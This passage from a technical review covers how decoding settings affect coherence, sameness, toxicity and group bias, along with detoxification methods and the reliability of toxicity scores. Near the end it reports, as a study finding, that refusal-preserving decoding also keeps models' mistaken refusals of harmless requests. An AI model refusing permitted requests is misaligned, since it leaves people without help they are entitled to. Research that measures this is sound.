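Hewitt and colleagues tested long-range coherence with human readers. They had GPT-2 Large write documents of at least 900 tokens, using the settings with the best MAUVE scores. Readers saw the opening of a document and two possible 70-token endings, and chose the ending that seemed more likely to belong to it. Top-p and eta sampling had almost identical MAUVE scores, 0.932 and 0.935, but readers preferred the eta ending 159 times and the top-p ending 118 times, with 17 ties. A gap that large in readers' preferences would rarely arise by chance,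 so readers noticed a difference that the MAUVE scores didn't reflect.

In a smaller study, readers preferred the real ending to the top-p one by 56 to 43, and to the eta one by 53 to 42. Chance could explain either margin. But the study doesn't show that GPT-2 wrote coherent documents, because readers never saw the middle of the documents, and an ending can do as well as the real one just by staying on the subject.

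### The same answer every time

The usual procedure is to generate one continuation for each of several thousand prompts, which can't show whether a model would give nearly the same answer each time it received the same prompt. Self-BLEU doesn't help because it compares answers to different prompts. It would also miss the similarity between two texts that express the same idea in different words.

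Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and had 25 models answer a selection of them 50 times each. They then compared embeddings of the answers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

A single model's answers to one request were usually very alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found an average similarity of 0.805 with 15 models, most of them newer. Answers from different models also resembled one another. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if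 every model had its own style.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept most of these measurements but question what they mean. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline, which have a typical similarity of only 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p sampling, 61.2% of all pairs for the same request were above 0.8. Some excess sameness therefore remains, but it is much smaller than it appears against the original baseline.

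The best-known example also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues examined 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in 3.3%, alongside many rarer images. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

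Neither study has the human baseline needed to match generated text with human text. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might use the image nearly as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models had written most of the answers they received.

Garcés Arias and colleagues suggest that truncation contributes to sameness by limiting different models to similar words. At k = 10, GPT-2 models of different sizes shared about seven of their ten candidates on average, as did Qwen2 models. These comparisons were only between models of the same family, which learned from similar data.

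Changing the sampler may not be enough to reduce sameness across texts. Similarity stayed high with min-p, though Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that min-p increases variety at all. Changing the prompt did more. Instructions to avoid clichés or reject the obvious metaphor reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

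### Using the measures only to rule out bad settings

Someone who uses these measures only to reject bad settings could accept these limits. Perplexity and repetition are good at detecting when a decoder loops or drifts into nonsense. They are also comparing outputs from one model, whose knowledge and bias towards certain ideas are the same under every setting, so the measures don't need to detect faults that all the settings share.

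Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the answers' perplexity under 56 language models. The correlation was weaker among answers of similar quality than across the whole set. This suggests that perplexity is less useful for choosing between two good answers than for spotting a bad one, although some weakening is inevitable when the range of quality is narrower.

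The defence is weaker where the setting itself causes the fault. Top-p and a probability floor can both pass a test of perplexity and repetition, even though one may rule out apt words and the other may let in false answers. The screening measures can't be used to choose between them. A test of factual accuracy could settle the choice for an encyclopedia, while the exclusion rate and readers' opinions would be more relevant for fiction. Checking for sameness requires several generated continuations of each prompt and, ideally, several human ones for comparison, but most reference collections have only one human continuation per prompt.

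## How toxicity changes with temperature, top-k and top-p

Looser truncation lets a model use more of the words that people use, including insults and slurs, so text that is closer to human text can also be more toxic. Researchers usually measure toxicity with Perspective API, a Google classifier that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) counts a text as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

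### Two sources of conflict

After a harmless prompt, most toxic words are in the low-probability tail, so a strict top-k or top-p limit excludes them. Loosening the limit brings perplexity and word frequencies closer to the human values, but it also makes those words possible again. If toxic words have a combined probability of 0.0002 at each step, a 200-token text has about a 4% chance of containing at least one under pure sampling, and no chance under a limit that always excludes them.

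The other conflict would remain even if the model were perfect, because some human text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in WebText, GPT-2's training data, and 2.1% of those in an open replica were toxic. A model that reproduced WebText exactly would write toxic documents just as often. At a rate of 4.3%, a batch of 25 texts would have a 67% chance of containing at least one toxic text.

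*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) trained language models on 556,000 Reddit comments about news articles. The models' comments closely matched the human ones on Perspective's scores, including toxicity, which is a success if the goal is to match human text.

A simple sum separates the two conflicts. If T(H) is the average toxicity of human continuations of some prompts, and T(s) is the average for text generated from the same prompts with settings s, then

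T(s) = T(H) + [T(s) − T(H)]

The term in brackets is the toxicity that the model and decoder add. Better models and settings can bring it to zero, but reducing toxicity below T(H) means deliberately departing from human text. Most developers would want to do that, so the human value is more of an upper limit than a target.

Simulations of online discussions are an exception, since a forum with no rude users would be unrealistic. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) chose settings for such a simulation with a score that rewarded a varied vocabulary and a small spread in toxicity. The lowest settings scored best on spread alone and the highest on vocabulary alone, and the compromise was a temperature of 0.8 with k = 50. The score did not include the distance from human toxicity, which would have tested realism more directly.

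### Ordinary prompts and toxic prompts

The most detailed study of decoding and toxicity, *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022), tested two models that are now old, GPT-2 Large and Salesforce's CTRL. It used 5,000 ordinary story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection of half-sentences from the web. The models wrote up to 200 tokens per prompt at various temperatures, values of k and p, and beam widths. Xu and colleagues averaged the Perspective scores of the continuations, leaving out the prompts.

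With story prompts, raising p made little difference to toxicity until p reached about 0.9 for GPT-2 Large and 0.8 for CTRL, after which toxicity rose. Lower temperatures reduced toxicity. Xu and colleagues concluded that toxic tokens are concentrated in the tail, which they describe as the last 10% of tokens for GPT-2 Large and the last 20% for CTRL. Those percentages are shares of total probability, so the last 10% can include nearly the whole vocabulary.

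They also report that a larger k makes text more toxic, but their results for GPT-2 Large at three common values of k don't show this. Scores here are out of 100.

| Prompts | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story prompts | 21.56 | 20.60 | 20.89 |
| Toxic prompts | 49.17 | 48.03 | 46.98 |

With story prompts, toxicity was slightly lower at k = 40 than at k = 10. It rose from k = 20 to k = 40, but only by 0.29 points. If the scores of individual texts had a standard deviation of 20 points, two of these averages would have to differ by about 0.8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Toxicity may still rise at much larger values of k, which allow more low-probability tokens. But choosing k = 10 over k = 40 would not reduce toxicity, and it would make the text less varied. The average of distinct-1 and distinct-2 was 54 at k = 10 and 68 at k = 40.

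With toxic prompts the trends reversed, and tighter settings produced more toxic text. After a hostile or obscene opening, the likeliest next words are often toxic, so favouring likely words makes toxic ones more common. The five-token example from earlier, with probabilities from 0.50 down to 0.03, shows both effects. If the toxic word is the least probable token, a temperature of 0.5 cuts its chance from 3% to 0.3%, and greedy decoding never picks it. The same temperature raises the toxic word's chance from 50% to 73% when it is the most probable token, and greedy decoding then picks it every time.

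Beam search was the worst choice for toxic prompts, especially with wide beams. Xu and colleagues suggest that searching for the most probable text overall selects likely words even more often and reinforces this pattern at each step. Loops may also contribute, because the most probable continuation of a prompt often copies part of it, and each repeated insult raises the toxicity score.

The prompt mattered far more than the value of k. Switching from story prompts to toxic ones added at least 26 points in the table above, while changing k moved the average by at most about 2 points. Gehman and colleagues found a similar difference between prompts using a single setting, p = 0.9. They drew 25 short continuations of each prompt from the smallest GPT-2. For 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic ones, at least one continuation was toxic. The rates for GPT-3, a model more than a thousand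 times larger, were 87% and 50%.

The human continuations of these prompts, which are the second halves of the same sentences, make a poor baseline. Gehman and colleagues picked equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so the collection is far more toxic than ordinary web text. If a sentence from the top band has a harmless first half, its second half is almost certain to be toxic. Estimating T(H) properly requires human texts chosen without regard to toxicity.

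### Whether the models amplified toxicity

Xu and colleagues also scored 5,000 samples of WebText, cut to 200 tokens, and found an average toxicity of 0.133. GPT-2 Large's stories averaged 0.209 at k = 40, and the other common decoding methods also produced text more toxic than WebText. To explain the difference, Xu and colleagues compared how often each token occurs in WebText with the average probability that GPT-2 gives it. The two had a correlation of 0.96, but GPT-2's distribution was flatter, which gives rare tokens more probability. Random sampling would therefore pick rare toxic tokens too often.

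The results for small k count against this explanation. At k = 10, truncation removes the tail, so errors there can't affect the text directly. Yet the stories were still more toxic than WebText, and their average toxicity of 0.216 was at least as high as at k = 20 or 40.

The evidence for flatness is also indirect. Xu and colleagues plotted only the 200 most frequent tokens, which are mostly function words and punctuation, while slurs and most swear words are much rarer. An average over all contexts also doesn't show how flat individual predictions are. Pure sampling from GPT-2 Large slightly overused rare words, but its Zipf's coefficient matched that of human text.

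A simpler explanation is that stories differ from web pages. WebText contains news, reviews and reference articles, while many story prompts call for conflict. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a stranger with a gun turns up at a teenager's door. The collection that supplied the prompts also contains stories people wrote in response, and their average toxicity would have been a better estimate of T(H). Without that estimate, the gap of about 0.08 could reflect amplification, the difference in genre or both.

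Unprompted text shows no sign of amplified toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues ran the smallest GPT-2 with no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 was 33%, which implies that about 1.6% of the texts were toxic, compared with 4.3% of WebText documents. But this comparison isn't decisive, because the generated texts had at most 20 tokens and a whole document has many more chances to contain something offensive.

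The rise in toxicity as p approaches 1 could occur even if the model gave toxic words the right probabilities. People use toxic words occasionally, often where they are hard to predict, so truncation removes some of them and loosening it brings them back. Only a comparison with human continuations of the same prompts can show whether the model produces too many toxic words.

### The recommended range

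Xu and colleagues compared their curves with Holtzman and colleagues' results for perplexity, repetition and Zipf's coefficient. For creative writing, they recommend a p of 0.8 or 0.9, which they say produces text similar to human text in perplexity and Zipf's coefficient, with little repetition or toxicity. They also recommend a k between 20 and 40, but base this only on repetition and toxicity.

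The GPT-2 comparison only partly supports this advice. By Holtzman and colleagues' figures, matching human perplexity requires a p slightly below 0.95, so 0.9 is fairly close and 0.8 is further off. A k of 40 gives a perplexity much further from the human level, and a k of 20 would be further still. The table below compares the options for GPT-2 Large.

| Setting | Predictability compared with human text | Toxicity with story prompts |
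|---|---|---|
| p = 0.8 | Too predictable | Below the point where it starts to rise |
| p = 0.9 | Probably somewhat too predictable | About where it starts to rise |
| p = 0.95 | Closest match (perplexity of 13.13 against 12.38) | In the range where it rises |
| k = 20 to 40 | Far too predictable (perplexity of 6.88 at k = 40) | About 21 out of 100 |

Choosing p = 0.9 instead of 0.95 excludes more of the less predictable words that people use. In the exclusion tests described earlier, which used five other models, it roughly doubled the share of human tokens ruled out. The lower setting also avoids some of the rise in toxicity, but Xu and colleagues plotted their top-p results without listing the values, so it is hard to judge whether the reduction is worth losing those words.

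A k of 40 has a greater drawback. It also produced clearly more loops than human text contains, so even the claim about repetition is too favorable.

The advice also depends on the prompts. With toxic prompts, tighter truncation made the output more toxic, so lowering top-p from 0.95 to 0.8 could increase toxicity in an application that receives abusive messages. Anyone choosing between shortlisted settings should score the toxicity of the output on both ordinary and hostile prompts. Toxic text is rare after ordinary prompts, so this takes large samples. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 2% and 3% requires about 3,800 texts per setting.

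### Negative text about demographic groups

An average toxicity score doesn't show who the hostile text is about. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, studied prompts that mention people by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, such as "The man worked as". The smallest GPT-2 model and the open 1.3-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo completed each prompt 100 times at each setting. The settings ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 for p, 0.4 to 0.9 for temperature, and 10 to 2,000 for k.

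They measured sentiment and regard instead of toxicity. Sentiment is the emotional tone of a sentence, and regard is how highly the sentence makes readers think of the group it mentions. Both can differ from toxicity. "The woman worked as a nurse until she died of cancer" is sad but not toxic, and a politely worded stereotype can show low regard without any rude words.

The share of negative text rose with variety, with a correlation above 0.83 for one set of prompts and above 0.90 for the other, while the gaps between groups tended to shrink. The table gives the share of completions with negative regard in two of the comparisons.

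| Comparison | At the low end of the settings | At the high end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, temperature: women | 15.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-2, temperature: men | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| Gap | 11.0 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-Neo, top-p: Christians | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-Neo, top-p: atheists | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| Gap | 23.4 points | 10.6 points |

The gaps shrank because text about the better-treated group got worse faster, and no group in the table was better off. A developer who looked only at the gap would prefer the looser settings, even though they produced more negative text overall.

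Restrictive sampling settings can also make a stereotype more prominent. In one published completion at p = 0.2, a woman works as a prostitute and a man as a mechanic at a local repair shop. In another at p = 0.8, the woman is a social worker and the man a lab technician. With few tokens to choose from, a model writes similar sentences repeatedly, so a group's result can depend on a handful of very likely phrases. These are single examples, but they show why reducing variety doesn't reliably protect the people a text describes.

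Dhamala and colleagues found more negative words as p increased, but they stopped at p = 0.9, roughly where toxicity began to rise for GPT-2 Large. Their finding therefore doesn't confirm Xu and colleagues' result. Generated text can evidently become more negative or less respectful well before its toxicity score changes.

Dhamala and colleagues found no consistent link between negative text and readers' ratings of quality. For temperature, though, three of the four correlations were between −0.84 and −0.88, so the better-rated settings usually produced less negative text. That makes the trade-off less severe than the results for variety alone suggest.

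*Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) supports the finding about negative regard but not the one about the gaps. It reports that top-p sampling produced more text with negative regard than the other sampling method it tested. But beam search, which produced the least varied text, had relatively low bias on several other measures, including how often gendered words appeared alongside particular terms.

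Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) found in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* that the decoding setting could change which group's text was more toxic. In 10-token continuations from GPT-2, text about men was more toxic than text about women at a temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, text about women was 1.07 times as toxic as text about men. Length had a larger effect, and with 50 tokens the ratio rose to 1.43. A comparison of groups at one temperature and one length is therefore weak evidence about other settings.

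### Evidence from newer models

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Xu and colleagues' comparison of settings on newer open models. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) is a replication study, but it uses GPT-2 and measures the model's baseline toxicity only at p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, so it can't show how toxicity changes with either setting.

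The effect of the prompt carries over to newer models. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave toxic and non-toxic prompts to seven models. The table shows the toxicity probability they reported for two base models and their post-trained versions.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
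| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |

These figures are probably the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic output. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average scores, but they can't be, because the average of the highest scores for Llama 3.1 8B on toxic prompts was only 0.84. If they are shares of prompts, post-training greatly reduced toxicity after harmless prompts, but toxic prompts still produced toxic text most of the time.

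Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, ran GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-4B on toxic prompts at two temperatures, though they did not design the experiment to compare them. They generated 3 samples per prompt at a temperature of 0.1 and 25 at a temperature of 1. One of their main measures is the highest toxicity score among the samples, which rises with the number of samples even if the temperature has no effect. If each text had a 20% chance of being toxic, at least one would be toxic in 49% of sets of 3 and in more than 99% of sets of 25.

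*DecodingTrust* (2023) provides the clearest direct comparison for post-trained models. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,200 highly toxic prompts, using four wordings of the instructions. Switching between greedy decoding and sampling at p = 1 never changed the toxicity score by more than 0.03. Greedy decoding scored higher in six of the eight comparisons, the same direction Xu and colleagues found for toxic prompts. Changing the wording had a much larger effect. Under greedy decoding, GPT-4 scored 0.17 with the first wording and 0.39 with the second.

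Even a post-trained model can become more toxic when its output is more varied. *Intent Factored Generation* trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on preferred and rejected chat replies. One wrote its replies directly, while the other first chose a few keywords at a higher temperature and then wrote a reply based on them. The keyword version's replies were more coherent and substantial, but they scored significantly higher on five measures related to toxicity. The paper suggests that wider exploration may reach unlikely but undesirable replies. This fits the idea of a toxic tail, but the two versions also differed in their training, so the higher temperature may not be the cause.

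Studies of social bias in recent models have mostly found small effects, and not always in the same direction:

- In a study of Nepali culture, *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), raising p from 0.3 to 0.85 or more increased average agreement with biased statements from 0.364 to 0.414. Bias in the models' own completions barely changed.
- *Position* (2026) compares two decoding settings across descriptions of Christian and Muslim men and women. The more random one, with a temperature of 0.7 and p = 0.95, changed the rate of stereotyped keywords by between −0.2 and +2.3 percentage points.
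- With DeepSeek-V3.2 playing video game characters, *FAIRGAMER* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made decisions slightly fairer, by about 5% at most.
- *DIF* (2025) found no clear pattern between temperature and implicit bias across models. It used the most common of three multiple-choice answers, which would hide much of the effect of random sampling.

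## Reducing toxicity by other means, and how far the scores can be trusted

Temperature, top-k and top-p are imprecise ways to control toxicity because they act on a word's probability, not its meaning. Lowering top-p removes improbable slurs, but it also removes thousands of harmless rare words, and after a hostile prompt it can make insults more likely. Other methods target toxic words directly, so the sampling settings can be chosen to match human text.

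### Blocking words

The simplest method is a blocklist. Gehman and colleagues took a public list of profanity and slurs and set the probability of any token that would complete a listed word to zero. With the smallest GPT-2, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic text in 25 fell only from 88% to 81% for toxic prompts and from 48% to 43% for non-toxic ones. A blocklist can't detect hostile sentences that contain no swear words. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that blocklists also remove harmless uses of the listed words.

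A softer version learns how strongly each token is associated with toxic text and adjusts that token's score accordingly. It lowered the two rates to 80% and 39% and raised the model's perplexity on web text from 18.0 to 19.0.

The lowest rates, 49% and 17%, came from PPLM (plug and play language model), which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state at every step. But PPLM took 14 seconds per text instead of 0.2, so Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 texts per prompt with it. Ordinary GPT-2's 88% would have been about 57% with that many, if every text were equally likely to be toxic, so the smaller sample explains part of the improvement.

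### Re-ranking against a toxic model

Xu and colleagues, who tested how decoding settings affect toxicity in GPT-2 Large and CTRL, also proposed a method called self-detoxification:

1. Give GPT-2 toxic prompts and collect what it writes, about 130,000 documents.
2. Train a small GPT-2 further on those documents to make a toxic model.
3. At each step of generation, keep the original model's k most probable tokens.
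4. Draw one of them using new probabilities that combine both models' scores.

If u_j is the original model's score for token j and v_j is the toxic model's, the new probability is

q_j = exp(α × u_j − v_j) / Σ_(i in V_k) exp(α × u_i − v_i)

The constant α sets how much weight the original scores get. Xu and colleagues set it to 0 for the strongest control, which makes q_j proportional to 1/t_j, where t_j is the toxic model's probability for the token. The original model then determines which tokens are candidates but does not affect their relative probabilities.

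This can make toxic text more likely. Suppose the original model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the third is an insult. The toxic model gives them 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. With α at 0, the new probabilities are 0.32, 0.48 and 0.19, so the insult is almost twice as likely as before. With α at 1, they are 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05.

On average, though, toxicity fell sharply. The table shows Perspective scores multiplied by 100, with diversity as the average of distinct-1 and distinct-2.

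| Prompts | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Diversity before | Diversity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, k = 10 | 21.56 | 13.97 | 54 | 83 |
| Stories, k = 40 | 20.89 | 14.02 | 68 | 77 |
| Toxic, k = 10 | 49.17 | 26.09 | 62 | 81 |
| Toxic, k = 40 | 46.98 | 24.16 | 73 | 71 |

PPLM did much worse in the same test at k = 10. It reduced toxicity only to 18.70 for stories and 46.02 for toxic prompts, and diversity fell to 13 and 19, which indicates heavy repetition.

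The rise in diversity may not be a good sign. Dividing by the toxic model's probability makes unlikely tokens of every kind more likely, much as inverse probability weighting does, and the text may score lower for toxicity partly because it makes less sense. In one published example, the prompt "I want you to hit me" leads to a garbled question about "the process of deciding in such a way I should hit you". Xu and colleagues reported neither perplexity nor readers' ratings, so the effect on fluency is unknown. Repeating the test with an ordinary GPT-2 in place of the toxic one would show how much of the fall in toxicity comes from dividing by a model's probability, whether or not that model is toxic.

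### Rewarding harmless continuations

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, kept the original scores and added a bonus to each of the top k tokens:

new z_i = z_i + β × ρ_i

The reward ρ_i runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the text with that token added looks less toxic. It comes from a second model, a GPT-2 Small that Deng and Raffel trained on two million comments with human toxicity labels. If two tokens' rewards differ by 0.1, a strength β of 10 multiplies the odds in favour of the token with the higher reward by 2.7, and a β of 100 multiplies them by 22,000.

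Deng and Raffel gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 non-toxic prompts and generated 25 short texts for each. They measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL.

| Setting | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 25.7% | 11.3 | 0.85 |
| k = 20, β = 10 | 7.6% | 12.5 | 0.81 |
| k = 20, β = 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 | 0.81 |
| k = 20, β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 | 0.76 |
| k = 50, β = 10 | 6.9% | 16.9 | 0.84 |
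| k = 50, β = 100 | 0.4% | 19.0 | 0.84 |

Here k mainly affects perplexity and β mainly affects toxicity. Raising k from 20 to 50 adds more than four points of perplexity but barely changes toxicity. Raising β from 10 to 100 removes more than 90% of the remaining toxicity and adds only one or two points of perplexity. A user could therefore choose k by comparing the output with human text, set β by toxicity, and then check perplexity again. Deng and Raffel treated lower perplexity as better and gave no perplexity for human text, so we can't tell from the table which k comes closest to human writing.

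The method was less effective with LLaMA 65B, a much larger model. At k = 20 and β = 100, the toxic share fell from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because the reward model splits text into different tokens than LLaMA does. The method added only about 3% to the computation for a model of this size, whereas GPT-2 Large needed 3.4 times as much computation as it did without the method.

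### Text by and about minorities

All these methods depend on a list or a classifier to decide what is toxic, and mistakes in either carry over into the generated text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several methods to GPT-2 Medium and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

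Detoxification also made the models worse at handling African-American English. The ordinary model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. Under the strongest setting of GeDi, which steers generation with a second language model, the ratio rose to almost 400. Crowdworkers also rated the detoxified models' continuations of African-American English prompts as less fluent and less relevant than those of the other prompts.

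Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the classifiers' training data. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the names of minority groups as signs of abuse. Perplexity rose partly because the training data consisted of comments and the test used tweets, but that difference can't easily explain why the rise was so uneven.

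Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed toxic documents from a model's training data. The model predicted text about female and male actors equally well before the filtering, but predicted text about women worse afterwards.

Perplexity can miss this kind of harm when a filter works on finished texts. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text, the average surprise of an n-token text can rise by no more than

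−(1/n) × ln ε

If a filter discarded nine out of ten texts about women, ε would be 0.1, and the perplexity of 100-token texts about women would rise by at most 2.3%. Counting how often generated texts mention each group is a more direct check.

Xu and colleagues counted how many texts mentioned a minority group with and without self-detoxification. Self-detoxification reduced the share from 0.030% to 0.014% with story prompts and from 0.151% to 0.082% with toxic prompts. In a batch of 5,000 stories, 0.030% is one or two texts, so the drop with story prompts shows very little. The drop with toxic prompts is only slightly stronger evidence, and some of the lost mentions may have been insults.

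The unfiltered model in Welbl and colleagues' study had a perplexity about twice as high on African-American English tweets as on White-Aligned ones. Top-p or top-k truncation would therefore probably exclude more of the words that speakers of the dialect use, even without a toxicity filter.

### Refusals in post-trained models

Post-training makes ordinary sampling settings matter less, because it teaches a model to refuse some requests and concentrates probability on fewer responses. When one response has nearly all the probability, temperatures of 0 and 1 usually produce the same text. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were about equally toxic under greedy decoding and sampling.

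The developer's training has a much larger effect. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models, now old, on 440 unsafe requests at a temperature of 0.7. The models fulfilled from under 10% to over 60% of the requests. Among the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, version 2 fulfilled 12% and version 3 fulfilled 35%. They also warn that testing at one fixed temperature may not fully capture a model's safety, because earlier research found that decoding settings can noticeably change it.

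Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect of temperature on seven open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B. They recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled new responses. At a temperature of 2.0, far above the usual range, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average. Refusals weakened as the temperature rose, so ordinary settings should weaken them less. Where a model's greedy response was a harmless answer, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the sampled responses were harmful.

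Most refusals probably survive because they are determined before the model writes anything. Given the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly whether the model would refuse. The wording is also very uniform. In one test set, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful prompts began with the same four words.

Howard and colleagues use this uniformity to protect refusals. Their system first generates a few tokens greedily. If they look like the start of a refusal, the system continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards them and samples as usual. This raised the preserved share to 98.3% and slowed other requests by about 2% to 4%. The method left the sampling of nearly all other responses unchanged, so their statistics would stay as the user had tuned them. It also preserves mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

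A toxicity score can't replace a test of whether a model refuses unsafe requests, because a response can give dangerous help in polite language. Xie and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels of whether a response fulfilled an unsafe request. On Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, Perspective API scored 0.01 and a small language model trained for the task scored 0.81.

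### What a Perspective score means

Perspective API measures rudeness, and its scores are hard to interpret even for that purpose. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the tool, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. The tool's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions let annotators label a comment toxic for either reason alone.

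Gehman and colleagues read a score as the probability that a text is toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If that adjustment was perfect, then in a collection where 4% of texts are toxic, a text scoring 0.5 would have a 4% chance of being toxic, and one scoring 0.9 would have a 27% chance. Counting every text above 0.5 as toxic could therefore greatly overstate the number of toxic texts.

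The tool also seems less reliable on generated text. Gehman and colleagues rated the toxicity of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 texts. Their ratings correlated with the tool's scores at 0.83 for the web documents but only 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. Unequal accuracy is a problem when comparing the toxicity of human and generated text.

Detoxification makes scoring errors more prominent. After the strongest measures, Welbl and colleagues' human raters judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of one filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Cutting texts at a fixed number of tokens can also leave only the first piece of a longer word, and a piece such as "ass" may trigger a high score.

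Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that the tool scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. Two hundred tokens of English are roughly 800 characters, so if the limit applied when Xu and colleagues scored their 200-token texts, their averages leave out more than a third of each full-length text, including any loops of insults near the end.

### Changing scores

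Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective API without numbering the versions, so the same text could get different scores on different dates. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts in February 2023. The number scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%).

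The changes also affected rankings. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, 24 changed places. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Adding or subtracting a constant can't correct old scores, because the updates affected some models' text more than others'.

Comparisons within one study are safe if the researchers scored all the texts at about the same time. The difference between k = 10 and k = 40 in Xu and colleagues' experiment is therefore more trustworthy than any comparison of their averages with a figure from 2020 or 2026. For this reason, Deng and Raffel rescored the texts from most earlier methods, but they used published figures for two methods that retrain the model. Later versions of the tool tended to give lower scores, so those two methods may look worse than they are.

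Shared training data can also make a method look better than it is. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model on comments that Jigsaw had released, then scored the results with Jigsaw's tool. If the reward model and the tool both wrongly rate a dialect as toxic, avoiding that dialect improves the score.

### The closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model or decoding setting on the same scale as the earlier results, or check those results by rescoring the texts.

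Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same snippets and see where it disagrees with Perspective. Converting scores between the two scales would be less certain for newly generated text, which has no scores in the archive.

Hartmann and colleagues find no existing classifier that has both a clearly defined concept of toxicity and reproducible results:

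- **Detoxify** is open and can run on a user's own computer, but it learned from Jigsaw's data and shares its concept of toxicity. It covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18.
- **OpenAI's moderation service** has 13 fixed categories, and the model behind its "latest" label can change.
- **Llama Guard and ShieldGemma** are open-weight models that judge text against a written policy. Whoever writes the policy defines toxicity, so results are comparable only if the policy stays the same.

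The position paper calls for a lasting replacement for Perspective with fixed versions, documented annotators, scores that reflect how much people agree, separate tests for each language and funding from several institutions. It doesn't test any candidates. It also acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the amount of criticism doesn't show that closed competitors are better.

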